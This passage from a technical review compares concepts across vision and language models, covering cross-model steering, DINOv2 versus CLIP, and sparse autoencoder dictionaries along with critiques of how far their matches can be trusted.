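| Language model (rise in score) | ImageNet classifier | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

In the Qwen3-VL experiment, Murphy and Brostow took the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's directions for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. When they put two dog photographs side by side and steered the patches of only one, the answer usually changed only for that half. The steering worked in 92 percent of tests across source models and pairs of objects.

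Steering also changed the model's answers about the object's properties, such as whether it has wheels. Where the answers for the original and new objects should differ, the steered model answered as it would for a real picture of the new object 74 percent of the time. But some of the effect doesn't depend on the original object, because the same change made Qwen3-VL name the new object 26 percent of the time on a plain grey image.

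This transfer is less surprising than transfer to a model trained without text, because Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text. The directions for its image patches are also computed from gradients backpropagated through its language model, so its agreement with Llama may partly be agreement between two language models.

The ImageNet classifiers are a stricter test. Murphy and Brostow used 19 vision transformers trained only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes. Each class's weight vector in the final layer takes the place of $u_t$. They fitted a rotation on some class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 test classes, and then tested it on those 120. Steering raised the target in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, in both directions.

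But the translated direction had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the steered model's own direction. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, so a direction for one breed of dog mostly promoted dogs in general. The part of the rise specific to a class was larger for the target than for any related class in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models share coarse structure, but much weaker evidence that they share fine detail. People also chose the 1,000 categories used to train the classifiers, so the training included human concepts.

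It isn't clear why a rotation works nearly as well as a linear map. Normalisation inside the networks is part of the answer. It divides each vector by its length, so the next layer could undo a rotation of the space but not a stretch. This makes angles within one model meaningful, but doesn't make them agree between models. When Murphy and Brostow trained small vision transformers without normalisation, the rotation's share of the linear map's effect didn't fall. They suggest that models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn from the same world, but leave this for others to test.

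### Models trained without labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no output for words or classes, so Murphy and Brostow trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of each of 14 frozen versions. They computed a direction for each class and compared these directions with those in the 23 language models. They measured similarity with mutual 10-nearest-neighbour scores over 161 class names, rescaled so that chance is zero.

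| Image model | Output directions | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers trained on labels | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.140 | 0.215 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 with randomly reinitialised blocks | 0.174 | – |

The control with randomly reinitialised blocks has its own newly trained classifier. It scores well above chance, probably because the classifier's weights reflect which classes look alike even in crude image features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 score below this control, so their trained layers add no agreement in output directions. Larger versions score slightly lower.

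In their activations, however, DINOv2 and DINOv3 arrange the classes almost as much like language models as the supervised classifiers do. This is consistent with DINOv2's success in blind matching and when joined to a sentence encoder. The low score of 0.140 therefore concerns how changes in a hidden layer affect the added classifier, and doesn't mean the models lack the concepts.

Murphy and Brostow conclude that models agree in J-space only if they have learned a meaningful output end to end. Their CLIP results partly support this. CLIP's image encoder does not output words, so they used its text encoder's vectors instead. CLIP models then agreed with one another about as well with random image-encoder weights as with trained ones, so the agreement came from the text encoder. After they removed the text encoder's contribution, CLIP's agreement with language models was only 0.07 to 0.13,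 below the 0.15 for activations.

Their own video experiments are evidence against a general rule about labels. V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder trained without labels to predict hidden parts of videos. Meta later froze it and trained a classifier on top, with four attention layers and a linear layer, to recognise 174 actions. In J-space, this model agreed with two supervised video models as closely as those two agreed with each other, and one rotation was enough to steer in either direction.

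An encoder trained without labels can therefore have output directions that match those of supervised models. The DINOv2 result may differ because its classifier was a single linear layer. A linear layer has to use the summary the encoder provides, while attention layers can learn to combine information from many patches. The video test also used actions instead of objects and compared V-JEPA 2 with video models instead of language models. Training the same kind of attention classifier on a frozen DINOv2 and repeating the comparison with language models would help separate these explanations.

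## Comparing the individual features models learn

Similarity scores and fitted maps treat each representation as a whole, so they can't show which properties two models have in common. Suppose model A encodes shape and colour, model B shape and texture, and model C colour and texture, all with equal variance and no correlation between the properties. Each pair of models shares a different property, but linear CKA is 0.5 for all three pairs. To find out which properties models share, researchers break each representation into features (single units or directions that respond to something recognisable) and compare them one at a time.

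### Neurons that respond to a concept

The simplest candidates for features are neurons, the individual units of a network. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". Training on captions probably encourages such neurons, since the word "spider" is likely to appear in the captions of all these images.

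Two years later, Dravid and colleagues ran the same images through different vision models and searched for units whose activations rise and fall together over the same image regions. They called the matching units Rosetta Neurons. The method needs no labels and works for models with different widths and training tasks.

Many researchers nevertheless gave up on neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). These neurons, called polysemantic, make matching between models unreliable. If one model has a cat-and-car neuron and another has separate neurons for cats and cars, none of these neurons has an exact counterpart, even though both models represent cats and cars.

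The usual explanation was superposition. A layer with 768 neurons has only 768 perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active at a time, the layer can store thousands of them along these directions with little interference. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, so researchers have to recover its direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

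A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. For an activation vector $x$,

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

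ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Together, these columns form the dictionary. For a model of width 768, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features. The training loss is

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$$

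The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every input, and they would be no easier to interpret than neurons. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

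The autoencoder learns its features without labels for what they mean, so researchers interpret each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

Separately trained dictionaries are not directly comparable, because feature 500 in CLIP's dictionary has no particular relation to feature 500 in DINOv2's. So researchers either match the features after training or train one dictionary for several models at once.

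### One dictionary for three image encoders

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a joint dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP (a close relative of CLIP) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 features.

1. Run the ImageNet training images through the three models and save the patch tokens from the last layer. Resample DINOv2's tokens to the same grid of patches as the others, and standardise each model's activations.
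2. Choose one model $i$ at random, say SigLIP.
3. Encode its activations $A^{(i)}$, which have one row per patch, as a sparse code $Z$:
$$Z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big)$$
4. From this one code, reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same patches, using each model's own decoder $D^{(j)}$.
5. Add up the reconstruction errors:
$$L=\sum_{j}\lVert A^{(j)}-ZD^{(j)}\rVert$$
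6. Adjust the encoder and decoder of the chosen model, then return to step 2.

SigLIP's code has to reproduce DINOv2's activations as well as its own, so each feature has to mean roughly the same thing in every model. As Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge, the loss therefore favours shared features. The number of shared features found depends partly on this loss, as well as on how similar the models are.

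To measure how evenly a feature is shared, they calculated the fraction $p_i$ of its activations that occur in each of the $M$ models:

$$\text{entropy}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. A feature that is active equally often in two models and never in the third has an entropy of $\log 2/\log 3\approx0.63$. The observed values peak at 1, where there are more than 1,000 features, and again at about 0.6. Few features are below 0.2.

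A feature can activate equally often in two models but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that activates in one model activates on the same patch in both others. This proportion was 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for the classifier and 0.266 for DINOv2. It was above 0.5 for the hundred or so features that contribute most to the reconstruction.

They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's contribution and the number of times it is active in all three models at once. Frequent activation raises both quantities, which accounts for part of this correlation.

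| Where the feature is active | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| All three models | Yellow, blue, curves, a bird against the sky, bolts, dog faces |
| Almost only DINOv2 | Converging perspective lines, tilted views, corners and top faces of boxes |
| Almost only SigLIP | A star or the word "star", musical instruments or printed notes, the letter C |

SigLIP's star feature resembles the spider neuron in CLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's geometric features to both parts of its training, matching different crops of a photograph and filling in hidden patches. Filling in hidden patches seems the more likely source, because a missing piece of a wall or road is easier to fill in if one knows which way its edges run.

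### Why a closer match doesn't mean more universal features

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model alone. They then paired each autoencoder's features one to one with those of the joint dictionary, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity between their directions.

| Model | Mean cosine, 1,000 features most often active in all models | Share of all features with a cosine above 0.5 | Activations that coincide in all models |
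| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 26% | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | 0.40 | 23% | 0.344 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.52 | 38% | 0.326 |

DINOv2's 0.65 compares two dictionaries of the same model. It shows that the features found for DINOv2 in joint training also turn up when DINOv2 is analysed alone, but not whether SigLIP or the classifier has them. Thasarathan and colleagues take the figure as a sign that some models may have more universal features than others, but only the last column concerns the other models, and DINOv2 comes last there. Over the whole dictionary, the classifier has the best match.

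A simpler explanation for the 0.65 is that sparse autoencoders fit DINOv2 better than the other two models. The separate autoencoders explained about 80 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activations and about 70 percent in the other models'. If DINOv2's activations separate more cleanly into features, any two dictionaries trained on them should be more alike.

To check this, one could train two ordinary dictionaries on the same model from different random starts and see how well they match. Without that baseline, the low shares of 23 to 38 percent are also weak evidence for another conclusion Thasarathan and colleagues draw, that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses.

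### Accidents and Brazil

Stevens and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on CLIP and DINOv2 and compared them by hand. One CLIP feature is active on images of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature they found was not reliably active on these images, and the ImageNet images that activated it most didn't show crashes. DINOv2 appears to split accidents among several visual patterns, such as crumpled metal.

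Another CLIP feature responds to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature is also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activate it most are of lamps.

Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language. A news photograph and a cartoon of a crash look different, but their captions may use the same word for both. This explanation is consistent with the image pairs that Liu and colleagues found in their controlled comparison, where CLIP grouped images by content and DINO grouped them by colour or style.

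However, the search only looked for CLIP's features in DINOv2. Looking for DINOv2's perspective-line features in CLIP might well give the opposite impression. Stevens and colleagues also don't count how many CLIP features lack a counterpart in DINOv2, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

They tested whether some features affect a model's output. Reducing a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a blue jay made a classifier identify the bird as a Clark's nutcracker instead, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 made a segmentation model label the sand as earth or water, while the labels for the rest of the scene changed little. The evidence for the accident and Brazil features is weaker because it comes only from looking at images.

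### What DINOv2's own features respond to

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2 alone, with about eight active per token. The dictionary explains more than 88 percent of the variance. They then checked which features matter for different tasks performed by a linear layer on top of DINOv2.

To study the features DINOv2 uses to estimate depth, Fel and colleagues altered images to remove particular cues, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only sharp edges, and recorded which features changed. The features fell into three main groups, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes of light, and to transitions between fine and coarse texture. DINOv2 learned these features without any depth information in training. The first group matches the perspective features that Thasarathan and colleagues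 found almost only in DINOv2, though Fel and colleagues didn't test other models.

For segmentation, the 50 most important features were all active along the outlines of objects. Classification used a much wider range of features, including features for objects and their parts. It also relied on what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. One of these is active everywhere in a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and it stops being active if someone removes the rabbit. A map of its activity would look like a background detector's, although the feature depends on the rabbit.

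Hundreds of features are active only on DINOv2's register tokens. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style, and a comparison that discards the registers would miss them. Only one feature is specific to the class token.

Labels can also mislead in CLIP. Ro, Choi and Kim (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) point out that a "dog" feature may depend on the whole animal or only on the texture of its fur. They took two crops of an image, shifted by one patch, and compared where a feature was active in the content they shared. Features that stayed in place carried mostly fine spatial detail, while those that moved carried information about the whole scene. A "dog" feature in CLIP and one in DINOv2 may therefore share a label but respond to different evidence.

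Fel and colleagues also doubt that a list of separate directions is the right description of DINOv2. Some directions come in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three features that mark a patch's position are active across the entire dataset, so they aren't sparse. Fel and colleagues propose that each token mixes a few typical examples, so that a concept corresponds to a region of the representation space. If so, two dictionaries may disagree because they divide the same region differently.

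### Matching image features with text features

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, trained separate dictionaries on image and text encoders and matched the features afterwards. They used 118,287 COCO images with their captions. For each feature $i$ of model $A$, they looked for the feature of model $B$ whose activations correlate with it best:

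$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \text{corr}\big(f_i^A,\,f_j^B\big)$$

A dog feature in DINOv2 should correlate with a dog feature in BERT, because the pictures that activate the DINOv2 feature have captions that activate the BERT feature. The score for a pair of models is the average of $\rho_i$, with more weight on more active features.

| From | To | All layers | Last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's image encoder | DINOv2 | 0.486 | 0.208 |
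| CLIP's image encoder | BERT | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| DINOv2 | CLIP's image encoder | 0.556 | 0.270 |
| DINOv2 | BERT | 0.233 | 0.216 |

Independent features would score only about 0.01 with this many images. Still, a correlation of 0.2 is low, and several features of one model may match the same feature of the other.

Across all layers, CLIP and DINOv2 are much more similar to each other than to BERT. In the last layer, however, CLIP's image features match BERT's features for the captions about as well as they match DINOv2's features for the same photographs. The two image encoders are therefore most alike in their earlier layers, which agrees with Karki and colleagues' finding that the effect of captions appears late. But DINOv2's average match with BERT is at least as high as CLIP's, so the average is not evidence that CLIP's features are closer to language.

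Cornet and colleagues ranked CLIP's 8,192 image features by how much better each matched the image encoders of two other image-text models than those of DINOv2 and two other vision models. The top 81 included features for children of a certain age, pets in odd situations such as wearing a tie, trains of every kind, and Italian food. Another was active on horses, skis, surfboards and bicycles, which are linked by the English verb "to ride".

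They then ranked the same features by how much better the features matched the text encoders BERT and DeBERTa than they matched the three vision models. Sixteen features were in the top 81 of both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. This is the best evidence so far that CLIP's distinctive image features come from language.

BERT and DeBERTa aren't GPT-style models, which Cornet and colleagues deliberately left out. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) comes closer to covering them by including a Qwen model in a joint dictionary for ten encoders. Its main experiment uses DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders. For each image-caption pair, the method adds the three models' scores for every feature and activates the same top features in all of them. A second loss trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' vectors.

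To check whether a feature means the same thing in different models, researchers compared the labels of the 50 items that activate it most in each one. An overlap of 1 means the labels are identical.

| Method | Overlap of labels |
| --- | --- |
| Same active features in all models, with the second loss | 0.80 |
| Same active features in all models, without it | 0.73 |
| Separate choice for each model, with the second loss | 0.26 |
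| Separate choice for each model, without it | 0.17 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.22 |

Most of the gain comes from forcing the same features to be active, so the 0.80 doesn't measure how much the models agree on their own. The code for a caption also contains information from the photograph, because the image encoders helped determine which of its features were active. The universal autoencoder did unusually badly in this test, explaining 11 percent of the variance in DINOv2's own vectors, compared with 77 percent in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiment.

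*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates studies that explain an existing model from studies that use sparse features to build a new system. *SAVERA* (2026) describes a clear case of the second kind. Its training adapts the vectors of a frozen image encoder until their sparse features align with those of captions, so the method itself creates the correspondence.

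A single dictionary for CLIP's shared image-text space has a different problem. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) models an image and its caption as

$$x_{\text{image}}=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad x_{\text{text}}=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

An image and its matching text have the same concept strengths $z_i$, but each concept may have one direction for images, $\phi_i$, and another for text, $\psi_i$. An ordinary autoencoder has only one direction per feature. If $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ differ enough, the autoencoder may learn two features for one concept, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that images and text don't share it.

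*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looks for shared features inside the vision-language model LLaVA. It compares the features active when LLaVA answers a question such as "What is a clock?" with those active when it describes a picture of a clock. The two sets overlapped for nearly all the classes examined. But the second set comes from the written description, which may contain the word "clock", so the overlap is weak evidence about how LLaVA represents the picture.

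### How far to trust a dictionary

All these comparisons depend on dictionaries that might have contained different features if the autoencoders had been trained again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. In a dictionary with 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders, the kind used by Thasarathan and colleagues and by Cornet and colleagues, varied more between runs than autoencoders trained with the penalty Stevens and colleagues used.

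The features that vary between runs seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

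Unstable features can still reflect real structure in a model's representations. Suppose a model represents dog breeds in a plane. One dictionary may use directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another may use directions at 45 and 135 degrees. No direction in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model, where different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different features.

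A feature that is missing from DINOv2's dictionary may therefore still be present in DINOv2. If each dictionary had a 30 percent chance of recovering a given feature, five independent dictionaries would all miss it 17 percent of the time. Cornet and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring CLIP's distinctive features to reappear in a second CLIP dictionary trained from a different random start, but they didn't train a second dictionary for DINOv2.

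Larger dictionaries also tend to have more specific features, and those described here for image encoders range from 6,144 to 32,000 features. A small dictionary might have one feature for damaged vehicles where a large one has several. Even when two models' dictionaries are the same size, the one that uses more features for geometry has fewer left for accidents.

The training images also limit what a dictionary can contain, since an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in them. Stevens and colleagues used ImageNet, a dataset built around categories of objects, not events or countries. But CLIP's dictionary learned its accident feature from the same images, so a lack of examples can't fully explain why DINOv2's didn't.

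The usual summary scores for a dictionary often don't distinguish features a model learned from structure that a network with random weights would also show. Training a dictionary on an untrained copy of each model would be a useful control.

### Whether single neurons are enough

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

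In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons, argues that the tangled neurons of Inception v1 were mostly a result of its architecture and of weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

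Some of the apparent confusion comes from looking only at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output, using the Jacobian lens that Murphy and Brostow used for steering. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

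*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. Its evidence on sparsity came from a single Qwen model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. The test measures how many of the most active neurons must be kept for each token to limit the rise in the model's loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so explaining a prediction in a larger model means examining many more neurons.

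The vision dictionaries are still needed despite these results. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress features in the vectors passed from layer to layer, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward networks. The autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2 work on the vectors passed between layers. Fel and colleagues also studied these vectors when they found that DINOv2's features spread over many coordinates, so their result and Cammarata's can both be true.

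Matching neurons directly would avoid the randomness of dictionary training, but not the randomness of training the models. Cornet and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that GPT-2 models trained from different random starts share only 1 to 5 percent of their neurons. If models that differ only in their random start have so few neurons in common, then failing to find a DINOv2 neuron that matches one in another model is poor evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept that neuron represents.
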